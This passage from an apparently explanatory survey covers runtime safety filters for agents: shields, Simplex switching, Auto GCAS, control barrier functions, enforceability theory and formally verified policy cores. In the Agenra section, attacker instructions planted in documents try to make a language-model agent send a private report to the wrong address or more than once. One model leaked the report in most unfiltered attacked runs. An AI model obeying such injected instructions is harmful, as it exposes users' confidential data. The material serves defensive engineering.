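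| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Round 1 removes the states in which the cart must crash on the next step, such as *d* = 0 at speed 3. Round 2 removes those in which it must crash within two steps, such as *d* = 2 at speed 3. Round 4 removes nothing, and the final values match *v*(*v* − 1)/2.

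The filter then passes an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in *S*. If the cart starts inside *S* and behaves as the model predicts, at least one action always meets this condition, so a safe choice is always available.

The "every outcome" condition matters when the agent does not fully control what happens. Suppose the floor is slippery and a moving cart sometimes slides one extra cell. At speed 2, it now needs two empty cells to be sure of stopping. Holding that speed when *d* = 3 would leave it with one or none, so the filter vetoes that as well, and only braking remains. A rare slide shrinks the safe set as much as a frequent one, because the procedure does not account for how often the cart slides.

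The same idea works for continuous motion. Hobbs and colleagues model a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at speed *v* and can brake at 1 unit per second squared. The vehicle is safe as long as its distance *D* from the obstacle satisfies 2*D* ≥ *v*². At 2 metres per second it needs at least 2 metres, the same as the warehouse robot's stopping distance.

Computing the set in advance is difficult for complicated machines. A cart with up to 100 empty cells and speeds up to 10 has only 1,111 states, but a machine described by ten quantities with 100 values each has 10²⁰. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for finding explicit safe sets generally do not scale to such systems, and that the sets they produce may be much smaller than the largest possible one. A filter that uses too small a set is still safe, but it wrongly blocks more actions.

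### Shields

A shield is a filter that a program computes from a formal specification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) developed the idea for computer hardware. Some hardware designs are too complex for engineers to prove correct, and suppliers do not reveal the workings of others. Engineers can attach a shield to the output of such a design to enforce a few critical rules without knowing how the design works.

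Their example is a set of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller might respond to pedestrians, traffic and the weather, but the shield has only three rules to enforce:

- The two roads never both have a green light.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

A shield could satisfy all of these rules by keeping both lights red forever. Bloem and colleagues rule this out by requiring minimum interference as well as correctness, which means the shield may change the controller's output only when necessary, and as little as possible. For the first two rules, the resulting circuit is tiny. It shows green to the highway if the controller requests it and no emergency vehicle is approaching. It shows green to the farm road under the same conditions, unless the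 controller has also requested green for the highway.

The third rule requires memory, because the shield must record which light was green before. The rule also makes the correction harder to choose. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller wrongly requests green for both roads. The shield can leave the farm road green or turn both lights red. If the controller next requests green for the highway alone, a shield that turned both lights red can grant the request, but one that left the farm road green must interfere again to insert an all-red step.

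The shield cannot predict the controller's next request, so it tracks every acceptable output the controller could have been meant to produce. It counts a second violation only when a later output fits none of these possibilities, a policy Bloem and colleagues call "innocent until proved guilty". After a violation, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most *k* consecutive steps, a limit set by the designer. If a second violation occurs during this recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but is no longer designed to keep its changes small.

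Earlier enforcement methods halted a program when it broke a rule, or held back its actions until they were shown to be safe. Neither works for traffic lights, which must show a signal at every moment. The shield therefore has to correct the output immediately, without information about what comes next.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields for agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them, so the shield has to work during training as well as afterwards. It enforces a safety specification, a rule whose violation shows up after a finite number of steps and which nothing afterwards can repair. The rule may concern a single state, such as keeping at least one litre of water in a tank, or a sequence, such as keeping a valve open for at least three seconds once it has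 opened. To enforce the valve rule, the shield tracks the time since the valve opened as part of the state.

The shield also needs a model of how the environment responds to actions. Alshiekh and colleagues use a coarse, finite-state model, which must allow for everything the real environment might do. They treat the safe set as the solution to a game in which the environment makes the worst possible moves and the system wins if it stays within the rules forever. The model can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as what the cart is carrying.

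There are two ways to install the shield. A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. With the cart at *d* = 3 and *v* = 2, the list would contain "hold" and "brake". A post-posed shield waits for the agent's choice and changes it only if it is unsafe, so it would replace "accelerate" with "hold" or "brake". Both use the same safe set. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) explains that an engineer can build a post-posed shield by picking one action from the list that the pre-emptive shield would offer, and should keep the agent's own choice whenever it is on the list.

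A pre-emptive shield lets the agent choose the permitted action that best serves its task. A post-posed shield has to choose the replacement action itself, usually without information about the task, but it works with any agent that outputs an action, including one that cannot accept a list of permitted actions.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared pre-emptive shields, which offer the agent a list of safe actions, with correcting shields, which replace an unsafe choice. In simulations of systems such as a car's cruise control and an oil pump, agents with pre-emptive shields performed better. However, those agents also trained with their shields in place, while the correcting shields were added only after training. An agent trained without a shield may learn a strategy that depends on actions the shield later forbids. The result is therefore good evidence for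 training agents with their shields in place, but weaker evidence that offering a list is better than correcting a choice.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture replaces a rejected action by handing control to a different controller. Its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which nobody has shown to be safe, normally runs the system. A simpler backup controller can stop the system or keep it stable. A monitor selects which controller runs the system.

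Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give the switching rule in a compact form:

*u*_act = *u*_des if *φ*(*x*, *u*_des) ∈ *S*, and *u*_act = *u*_b otherwise.

Here *x* is the current state, *u*_des is the input the main controller proposes, *u*_b is the backup controller's input, and *u*_act is the input the machine receives. The function *φ* predicts the state one time step later if the machine follows *u*_des. If that state is in the safe set *S*, the filter passes *u*_des to the machine. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over while it can still keep the machine inside *S*.

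The monitor can do without a complete map of *S* by simulating the backup controller from the predicted state and checking that the machine breaks no rule on the way to a condition in which it can remain indefinitely. For a ground vehicle, that condition might be standing still in a safe place. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a holding circle for an aircraft that cannot stop in the air, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. This check is much easier than mapping every state and adapts more easily when the surroundings change. But the prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. The check also covers only manoeuvres the backup can perform. If a robot could avoid a person only by swerving and its backup can only brake, the monitor will treat the state as unsafe and intervene earlier than necessary.

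The designer also has to decide when the filter returns control from the backup. An unlatched filter returns it as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make the system switch rapidly between the two controllers. This "chatter" wears out motors and makes the ride unpleasant. Nesti and colleagues add that switching between controllers can make a system unstable. A latched filter keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition holds, such as a fixed time passing or a person approving the return. This avoids the rapid switching but takes more time away from the task.

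Nesti and colleagues built the architecture around neural-network controllers for a balancing pendulum and a small rover. Software isolated the neural network from the monitor and backup, which ran on the same computer. This protects the backup if an attacker takes over the part of the computer that runs the network. The backup can also step in when the network takes too long to answer, which may be as dangerous as a wrong answer in a fast-moving system. For the pendulum, the monitor used a mathematically derived region from which the backup could restore balance. The rover's surroundings were too complicated for such a calculation, so the engineers set limits on its speed and distance from obstacles.

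In the classic design, engineers must verify the backup controller before use. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by having the monitor store a complete escape plan. At each step, the backup controller generates a sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's proposed command and ends in a permanently safe condition. If the monitor's simulation confirms that the sequence is safe, the sequence replaces the stored plan. If the sequence fails the check, or the calculation takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the old plan.

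In the cart example, at *d* = 3 and *v* = 2, the agent proposes holding speed, and the backup controller supplies the sequence "hold, brake, brake". The monitor confirms that this stops the cart in time, so the cart holds its speed and the monitor stores "brake, brake". On the next step, the agent proposes accelerating. Every sequence that begins this way ends in a crash, so the monitor rejects the proposal and the cart carries out the first stored "brake". The remaining "brake" is enough to stop the cart.

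The monitor replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan, so the machine always has a safe plan if it started with one and the model used in the check is accurate. Under those conditions, a faulty backup controller can make the filter intervene too often, but it cannot cause a crash. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s, including a group of 15 that had to cross a circle. Two aircraft collided when the neural networks flew them without the filter, but with it all the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

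### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS, the system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot in 2016, is a Simplex filter in military service. The pilot is the main controller, and the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this manoeuvre, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety margin. When the predicted path meets that margin, the system takes over. It keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground, so it is a latched filter with an automatic release.

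Its designers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last even though it is the system's purpose, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical in getting pilots to accept the system. Pilots routinely fly fast and low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

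A 1995 study tested when an intervention would count as unnecessary. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable. Researchers measured how much later the pilots could have pulled up and still just scraped the ground. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If less time than that remains, an intervention does not count as unnecessary, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

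The pilot can switch the system off, interrupt a manoeuvre, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for very low flying. The system also disables itself when its manoeuvre would be harmful or would not work, such as during landing, when refuelling in the air, or when flying too slowly. It also disables itself if a part it depends on fails, because with a faulty navigation system, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Fatmi's payment gate does the opposite, denying or deferring payments when it has a fault. Withholding a payment is usually harmless, whereas the aircraft's fallback action is a violent manoeuvre that is safe only if the measurements behind it are correct.

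*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system could prevent 98% of these deaths and credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier count by the laboratory was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. The counts probably differ because the pages were written at different times.

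These figures are strong evidence that the filter can save lives in ordinary service. But they count only successes, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the number of unnecessary pull-ups.

The Air Force has also developed a version that avoids collisions between aircraft. The fallbacks can conflict, because diving away from another aircraft is a poor choice close to the ground. The combined system, Auto ICAS, accounts for both dangers when it selects a manoeuvre. Engineers can instead keep the filters separate and deal with the most urgent danger first. That makes each filter easier to check, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that escaping one danger may then break another rule, such as a ban on entering certain airspace.

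### Changing the action as little as possible

Switching to a backup discards the agent's proposal completely, even if a small adjustment would have made it safe. A control barrier function lets the filter calculate that adjustment. The filter solves this optimisation problem many times a second:

*u*_act = the input *u* in *U* that minimises ‖*u* − *u*_des‖²,

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0.

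The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
- *U* is the set of inputs that the machine can physically carry out.
- *u*_des is the agent's proposal, and *u*_act is the input that the filter sends on.
- ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² is the squared distance between a possible input and the proposal.
- *f*(*x*) describes how the state would change with no input, and *g*(*x*)*u* describes what the input adds.
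- *h*(*x*) is the barrier function. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.
- ∇*h*(*x*) is the gradient of *h*, so the first term of the constraint is the rate at which *h* changes under input *u*.
- *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. It determines how quickly the system may approach the boundary.

Deep inside the safe set, *h* is large and the constraint allows it to decrease quickly, so most proposals pass unchanged. On the boundary, *α*(*h*) is zero and the constraint does not allow *h* to decrease, so the system cannot leave the safe set.

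The warehouse robot provides an example. It moves at speed *v*, has a person *D* metres ahead, and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. A suitable barrier function is *h* = 2*D* − *v*², which is zero when the robot has just enough room to stop. *D* falls at rate *v* and *v* changes at rate *u*, so *h* changes at rate −2*v*(1 + *u*). If the designer chooses *α*(*h*) = *h*, the constraint becomes

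*u* ≤ (2*D* − *v*²)/(2*v*) − 1.

For a robot that wants to hold its speed at 2 metres per second, the filter responds as follows:

| Distance to the person | Highest permitted acceleration | Effect on the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 1 | Passes unchanged |
| 4 m | 0 | Passes unchanged |
| 3 m | −0.5 | Becomes half braking |
| 2 m | −1 | Becomes full braking |

A switching filter would let the robot continue at full speed for longer and then make it brake as hard as possible. The barrier function slows it earlier and more gently. The designer can adjust this by changing *α*. With *α*(*h*) = 2*h*, the robot could still hold its speed at 3 metres but would have to brake more sharply afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues found the same difference when they simulated a vehicle that kept trying to accelerate towards an obstacle. The barrier-function filters intervened more gradually than the switching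 ones and were slightly more conservative.

Finding *h* is the difficult part. The distance *D* alone would not work for the robot, because the rate at which *D* changes depends on the current speed and not directly on the acceleration. The constraint would therefore contain no *u*, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. Engineers can include the speed in *h*, as above, or apply the barrier condition again to the rate of change. Ravaioli and colleagues wrote software that calculates the necessary derivatives automatically, because engineers easily make mistakes when calculating them by hand. *h* must also leave at least one permitted input everywhere in the safe set. The robot's *h* does, since full braking satisfies the constraint even at 2 metres.

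If engineers have found a suitable *h*, the filter needs no separate backup controller. If not, they can build the constraint from simulations of a backup controller, as in Simplex.

Changing the input as little as possible can set the task back more than a larger change would. If a person stays in the aisle and the planner keeps proposing to drive on, the filter will slow the robot until it stops in front of them. Turning into the next aisle is a bigger change, but it might have delivered the pallet sooner. The method also needs a meaningful way to measure the distance between actions. Half the braking force is closer to full braking than no braking is, but two commands that delete different folders may differ by one letter and have very different consequences.

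### Suspending a plan and resuming it

When the obstacle is temporary, the agent may only need to wait. In *Reliable Intention Selection in BDI Agents with Recovery Shields*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2025) present a filter, or shield, that pauses a BDI agent's intention (a plan it has committed to) and resumes it later. In their earlier design, a plan that violated its shield failed, and the agent had to start again or find another plan.

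The programmer attaches a rule, written in temporal logic, to a plan. While the plan runs, the filter records changes in the agent's beliefs and goals, including those that other agents cause, and checks this record against the rule before each command. If the record breaks the rule, the filter suspends the intention. When the cause of the violation lies outside the plan, the filter also generates a recovery shield, which specifies when the intention may resume. The filter finds the first event that broke the rule, and the intention may resume only after that event and every event since have been reversed, so the agent must lose any belief it gained and readopt any goal it dropped.

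In their demonstration, a personal assistant books a dentist's appointment for 15:00. The plan's rule is that 15:00 must not become blocked during the booking. Partway through, the user tells the assistant that the time is no longer free, perhaps because a friend has suggested going to the cinema. The filter suspends the booking and generates the condition that the block must be removed. When the friend cancels, the user removes the block and the assistant continues from where it stopped.

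In the published code, the assistant sends its request to the dentist at the start of the plan, and the user reports the conflict a second later. The suspension therefore appears to hold back only the steps after the request, and the dentist can still confirm the appointment. Ferrando and Cardoso monitor beliefs and goals instead of actions because there is no general way to undo many actions, such as sending a message. A filter that has to stop a message must therefore check it before the agent sends it.

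The recovery condition can also require more than is necessary, or something that never happens. In another of Ferrando and Cardoso's examples, two outside events interrupt a plan between a belief and the goal that should follow it, and the filter waits for both events to be reversed, even if they have no bearing on the plan. They acknowledge that a condition may contain unnecessary requirements and that a suitable one may not exist. They also assume that the agent can observe every relevant event. If the agent misses the message that frees the appointment, the booking stays suspended.

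Resuming a suspended plan can also conflict with the literal wording of the rule that suspended it. The rule that 15:00 must not become blocked during the booking stays broken once a block appears, even if the block is later removed. Resuming makes sense only if the programmer meant that 15:00 must be free when the assistant acts. Suspension therefore suits temporary conditions, such as an occupied time slot or a closed door, better than events that must never occur. The dentist scenario is a demonstration and does not measure how often suspension lets a plan succeed or how long the delays last.

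Waiting is also an action with consequences, because the system keeps changing. If the cart does nothing at *d* = 1 and *v* = 2, it holds its speed and crashes. A filter can safely suspend a plan only if the system will stay within the safe set during the suspension.

### What each response costs the task

A filter can also simply refuse the action. This is the easiest response to build, since the filter needs neither a backup controller nor a model of the machine. But the agent then has to find another way to complete its task, and it may repeat the same proposal or give up. Refusal also depends on inaction being safe. The four responses compare as follows:

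| Response | Cost to the task | What makes it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a backup | The task stops, often abruptly, until the main controller regains control | The backup can recover from the current state |
| Change the action as little as possible | The agent continues, but more slowly, and may get stuck | An accurate model and a valid barrier function |
| Suspend the plan | A delay of unknown length | Nothing bad happens while the agent waits |
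| Refuse the action | The agent must find an alternative or abandon the task | Doing nothing is acceptable |

For a vehicle in motion, switching and small changes are usually the only reasonable options. Switching is easier to understand and check, which matters when people have to trust the filter. Pilots liked that Auto GCAS performs a manoeuvre they had been trained to fly themselves. Small changes are better when the filter intervenes often. An emergency pull-up a few times in an aircraft's life causes little disruption, but a delivery robot that brakes hard whenever someone walks past would be slow and might damage its load.

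Software agents can more often wait or accept a refusal without serious harm. If the purchasing agent proposes a €9,000 order to an unknown supplier, the filter can hold the order until someone approves the firm, and the company loses only time. Reducing the order to €5,000 to fit a spending limit would be a smaller change than cancelling it, but it makes sense only for goods that are useful in smaller quantities, such as ink, and not for a single machine.

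Engineers can measure some of these drawbacks directly. Hobbs and colleagues suggest recording how long the filter is in control, how much it changes the inputs, whether it intervenes earlier than necessary, and how large its safe set is. A fair comparison uses the same main controller for each filter, since one that proposes more unsafe actions triggers more interventions. None of these measures shows whether the task was completed, so a filter that rarely intervenes could still score well while blocking the one action that the task requires.

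A single system can use several responses in turn. When a person steps into the aisle, the warehouse robot's filter can slow the robot gradually, brake fully if the person comes closer, and suspend the delivery once the robot has stopped. If the aisle stays blocked, the filter can cancel the delivery and leave the planner to choose another route.

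## What can be proved about a filter, and on what assumptions?

Proofs about filters mostly concern soundness and transparency. A filter is sound if it lets nothing unacceptable through, and transparent if it never blocks or amends acceptable behaviour.

Let *σ* be the sequence of actions an agent proposes during a run, *F*(*σ*) the sequence that remains after the filter handles each proposal in turn, and *P* the set of runs that the specification accepts.

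- The filter is sound if *F*(*σ*) ∈ *P* for every *σ*.
- The filter is transparent if *F*(*σ*) = *σ* whenever *σ* ∈ *P*.

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to €10,000 a month, and the agent proposes orders of €6,000, €3,000 and €2,000. A filter that adds up the month's orders passes the first two and vetoes the third. This filter is both sound and transparent. A filter that vetoes every order is sound but not transparent. A filter that caps each order at €2,500 is neither, because it blocks the acceptable €6,000 order but lets the agent place five orders of €2,400, which total €12,000.

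Some properties of a filter are easy to prove but give little assurance of safety. Dinu and Zeba prove that applying their filter twice has the same effect as applying it once. This holds for any set of checks, even an empty set that passes everything, and they point out that it does not imply safety. To prove safety, they assume that each unsafe action in the class of threats they consider is blocked by at least one check. This is close to assuming soundness, so anyone who uses the theory still has to supply most of the justification.

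### Filters that can only halt a run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program would do later or might have done instead. Write *p*(*σ*) for "run *σ* is acceptable". The monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

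1. It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If *p*(*τ*) is false for a finite run *τ*, then *p*(*τσ*) is false for every continuation *σ*.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If *p*(*σ*) is false, then *p* is already false for some finite beginning of *σ*.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which shields for learning agents also enforce. One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and switches to the second when the program first reads a file. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor halts it.

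A violation can occur at a definite moment even if no single action looks wrong. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical evacuation agent that makes four calls: it obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo manifest, and sends the aircraft across. The manifest's cargo field looks ordinary, but its free text mentions ammunition. A medical aircraft that carries ammunition loses the protection its marking claims, so the crossing is a violation. A filter can stop the crossing if it keeps a record of the marking, the manifest and the aircraft's position. The filter cannot establish whether anyone intended to deceive the enemy, which would make the act a more serious offence, so the rule refers only to facts the filter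 can check.

Schneider shows that when several monitors of this kind run on the same program, they together enforce all their rules, so designers can write and check each rule separately. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule than required also enforces the required rule, although it may halt some acceptable runs.

A monitor may be unable to enforce a rule even when the three conditions are met. Suppose a rule says that no user may wait more than 30 seconds for a shared printer. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing. If the limit were 30 program steps, halting would work. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's account by distinguishing actions that a filter can prevent from those it can only observe. The warehouse robot's filter can prevent a motor command but not a person's step into the aisle. It can therefore rule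 out collisions only while the robot is in a safe set that allows for anything the person might do.

### Filters that hold back and insert actions

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied more powerful monitors, which can suppress an action without halting the program and can insert actions of their own. They later proved that such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

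For example, a company might require a ledger entry for every order. A run that contains only the order breaks this rule, but adding the entry later fixes the violation, so the rule fails the second condition. A filter that can only halt the agent has no good response when the agent proposes the order. If it allows the order, the agent may stop without making the entry. If it halts the agent, it may block a run that would have been acceptable.

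A filter that can hold actions back avoids this choice and is both sound and transparent. It holds the order until the agent proposes the ledger entry, then releases both. If the agent never proposes the entry, the filter never releases the order, and an empty run breaks no rule.

The method works only if the agent can continue while the filter holds the order. If the ledger entry has to include the supplier's confirmation number, the agent waits for the number while the filter waits for the entry. The filter could give the agent a made-up number, but then it would have to correct the ledger later. It could also write the entry itself if it had the necessary information. Physical actions, such as changing a traffic light, often cannot be delayed.

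### Duties without deadlines and secrets

A filter that can only halt an agent cannot enforce a duty with no deadline. Schneider's example is a rule that a customer who pays must receive the service. Once the seller has taken the money, the filter can block every action except providing the service. But the seller can still do nothing, and no finite record proves that the service will never arrive.

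A filter that can insert actions might refund the customer, but it has to choose when. If it sends the refund after a week and the seller would have delivered the next day, the filter has changed an acceptable run. Companies usually add a deadline, such as delivery or a refund within 14 days. The rule is then enforceable if the filter can always issue the refund in time, although a seller who would have delivered on day 15 now breaks it.

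Secrecy fails the first condition because checking it requires comparing runs. Suppose the purchasing agent negotiates for a printer and must not reveal the most it can pay. The supplier asks for €4,500. The agent accepts if its maximum is €5,000 and declines if its maximum is €4,000. Neither answer breaks a rule on its own, but the supplier learns something about the maximum from either one. To detect the leak, the filter would have to compare the agent's answer with the one it would have given with a different maximum, and a record of the actual run does not contain that second answer.

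Filters can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that judges each run separately. One such rule, the ban on sending messages after reading a file, stops messages from carrying file contents, but it also blocks every harmless message the program might have sent afterward. The equivalent for the negotiating agent would be a ban on any reply that depends on its maximum price, which would make the negotiation pointless. The company probably has to accept some leakage and limit how much the agent reveals.

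### The undecidability objection

A more general objection is that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it will do harm. The argument builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether running it will delete a company's records. Take any program *Q* and write a new program that runs *Q* inside a simulated computer, where it cannot affect anything real, and then deletes the records if *Q* stops. The new program deletes the records exactly when *Q* stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether *Q* stops. Turing showed that no method can decide this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

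This matters for agents that write and run code, because the filter has to judge a proposed script before it runs. The objection is weaker for many other filters. A cart with 1,111 possible states has a finite model, so a program can check every state. A filter on a payment only has to compare the amount, the recipient and the history with its rules, without predicting everything the agent will do afterwards.

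Even with scripts, the filter can check each action as it happens instead of judging the whole script in advance. Schneider describes a method that inserts a check before each memory access in a program before the program runs. He and a colleague built prototypes for Intel processors and Java that extended this to other rules. The checks stop the forbidden action but may leave a task half finished. If a script moves 200 files and its hundredth move breaks a rule, the filter stops it with 99 files in the new folder and 101 in the old one.

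A filter can also reject whatever it cannot prove acceptable. With proof-carrying code, which Schneider discusses as a way to avoid run-time checks, a program comes with a proof that it obeys the rule, and the recipient checks the proof mechanically before running the program. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and for some rules and programming languages a compiler can produce the proof automatically.

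Such a filter will wrongly block some harmless programs because they arrive without a proof it can verify. Better engineering can make these wrongful blocks less common but cannot eliminate them. If a sound checker that always reached a verdict were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could list those programs as exceptions and obtain the perfect checker that Turing's result rules out. Undecidability therefore rules out a filter that is both sound and transparent for all programs, but it does not rule out a sound one or show how many useful programs a sound one would block. A script that copies three named files may be easy to prove acceptable, while one that downloads and runs further code may be impossible to prove acceptable in advance.

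### Verifying the consequence engine

Dennis and colleagues proved that their consequence engine follows its priorities, but they also calculated that a person it was meant to protect would usually fall into a hole.

They used a model checker for Java programs. To test the priorities, they checked the engine alone, with no robot or room around it. The engine had to choose from four abstract actions. For each action, the simulated prediction could include any combination of four outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human has a collision, or the robot has one. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together, and the model checker explored all of them. Among other properties, it confirmed these:

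- If the engine selects an action that it predicts will put the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action.
- If it selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, every other action would put the robot in the hole, put the human in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

The calculation about the fall comes from an earlier stage of the same work, in which Dennis and colleagues placed the engine in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Using a model checker, the researchers confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, but they could not confirm that the humans stayed safe. A second tool, which calculates probabilities over all possible runs, showed that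 the first human never fell into the hole and the second fell in with probability 0.71875.

The cause was the robot's first move. At the start neither human had moved, so the engine predicted no danger to them and let the robot go anywhere that was safe for the robot. It always went to a far corner, which was the safe square closest to its goal. When the second human approached the hole, the hole lay directly between the robot and the human, so any straight path to the human would have taken the robot into it.

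At that point, every available move had the same predicted result for the second human, so the engine satisfied its priorities even when it selected a move that left the human to fall. The proof compares the predicted outcomes of the robot's available moves. It does not establish that any of those moves is good, or that the robot's earlier moves kept a good one available. Dennis and colleagues also proved that a human does not fall in if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them. This result holds for both humans, but the robot often had no safe path to the second.

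The engine looks only one action ahead, which Dennis and colleagues list as a limitation. Looking further ahead could have shown that the far corner was a poor place to wait. It might not have saved everyone, since both humans could move towards the hole at once and force the robot to choose between them. In that case the safe set would not include the starting position, and no filter could guarantee their safety from there.

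The figure of 0.71875 applies to this small grid and cannot be used to predict how real robots would perform. The researchers note that a different rule for choosing between squares would have changed the outcome. In the earlier trials with physical robots, the robot saved at least one of two "humans" in more than half the runs.

The proof also applies only to the program the researchers checked. The original engine was written in Python, but they verified a new version written in a language built on Java. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, warns that rewriting an agent for a verification tool, often partly by hand, gives no guarantee that the new model matches the original. Engineers can avoid this problem by running the verified program on the robot, which Dennis and colleagues proposed as future work.

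### Agenra, a policy core proved in Lean

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a filter for language-model agents and wrote its core in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The filter runs much of the code that their proofs cover.

In the main example, an agent has to send Alice the public parts of a private report, once. The documents it reads may contain an attacker's instructions to send the full report, use another address or send the message again. The application's policy requires that the message come from a tool called Sanitize, which selects the public fields, and that the address come from a particular directory lookup. The policy allows only one attempt to send.

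The Lean core retrieves the stored values that each proposed call refers to, so the agent cannot claim to send the summary while sending the full report. The core checks how confidential the values are, where they came from, who will receive them and how many attempts remain. If it permits the call, it deducts the attempt before the mail tool runs. A failed attempt still counts, because the filter may not be able to detect whether the message went out.

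Much of the work concerns changes to a policy. When each permission allows a limited number of uses, widening one can unexpectedly block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden action. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under the first permission and file A once under the second, so it can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. The core uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves none for B. The agent can also now delete A twice, once under each permission, which the original policy did not allow.

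No better rule for choosing permissions solves this in every case. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, a request for A has to use up one of them. A filter that does not know whether the agent will need B or C next cannot always choose correctly. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore keep the simple rule and prove which policy changes are harmless to existing tasks. On 51 policy changes they wrote themselves, their checks certified all 21 that preserved the required tasks and none of the 30 that did not. Those changes may not be typical of the ones administrators make.

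A change can be unsafe even if it keeps every existing task possible. If an administrator raises the limit on sending the report from one to two, the agent can still do everything it could before, but it can also send the report twice.

The main results, some checked in Lean and some partly proved on paper, depend on these conditions:

| What the researchers prove | What they take on trust |
|---|---|
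| A certified policy change keeps every task that the old policy allowed | The filter handles one call at a time, and the tools return the same results as before |
| If a rule requires a value to come from a particular tool, a permitted call uses a value from that tool | The records of where values came from are complete, and the tool does its job |
| Each call that needs approval uses up one unused approval for exactly that call | The reviewer judged the call correctly, and the agent cannot issue approvals |
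| No message contains confidential data unless a declared release step has processed it | The original labels are correct, and the release step removes every secret |
| A completed search finds any violation within a chosen number of steps | The model covers every result that the tools and reviewers could produce |

All of these results also assume that the Lean compiler and the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the core work correctly, and that tools do only what their descriptions state. When Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested the last assumption by leaving some of a batch tool's effects out of its description, the filter let through an undeclared deletion.

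The proofs do not make up for rules missing from the policy, because the core can correctly enforce a faulty policy. An earlier version of the report policy did not require the message to come from Sanitize, so the filter allowed the agent to send Alice unrelated public text. The researchers added that requirement, but an agent could still pass an attacker's text through Sanitize and send the result. Preventing this required another rule.

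The researchers also tested an earlier version with live language models. The model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacked tasks without a filter, and in none with either Agenra or a simpler filter that the researchers had written by hand. Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks in every version of the experiment. The test is evidence that checking calls works, but it does not show that the proved core is safer than the handwritten filter. The proof has the advantage of also covering sequences of calls that the researchers did not test.

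### The assumptions behind every proof

A proof about a filter applies to a working system only if the specification is correct, the model is adequate, the filter's information is true, every action passes through the filter, and the filter runs correctly and on time. The proof does not establish any of these conditions, so engineers need separate evidence for each.
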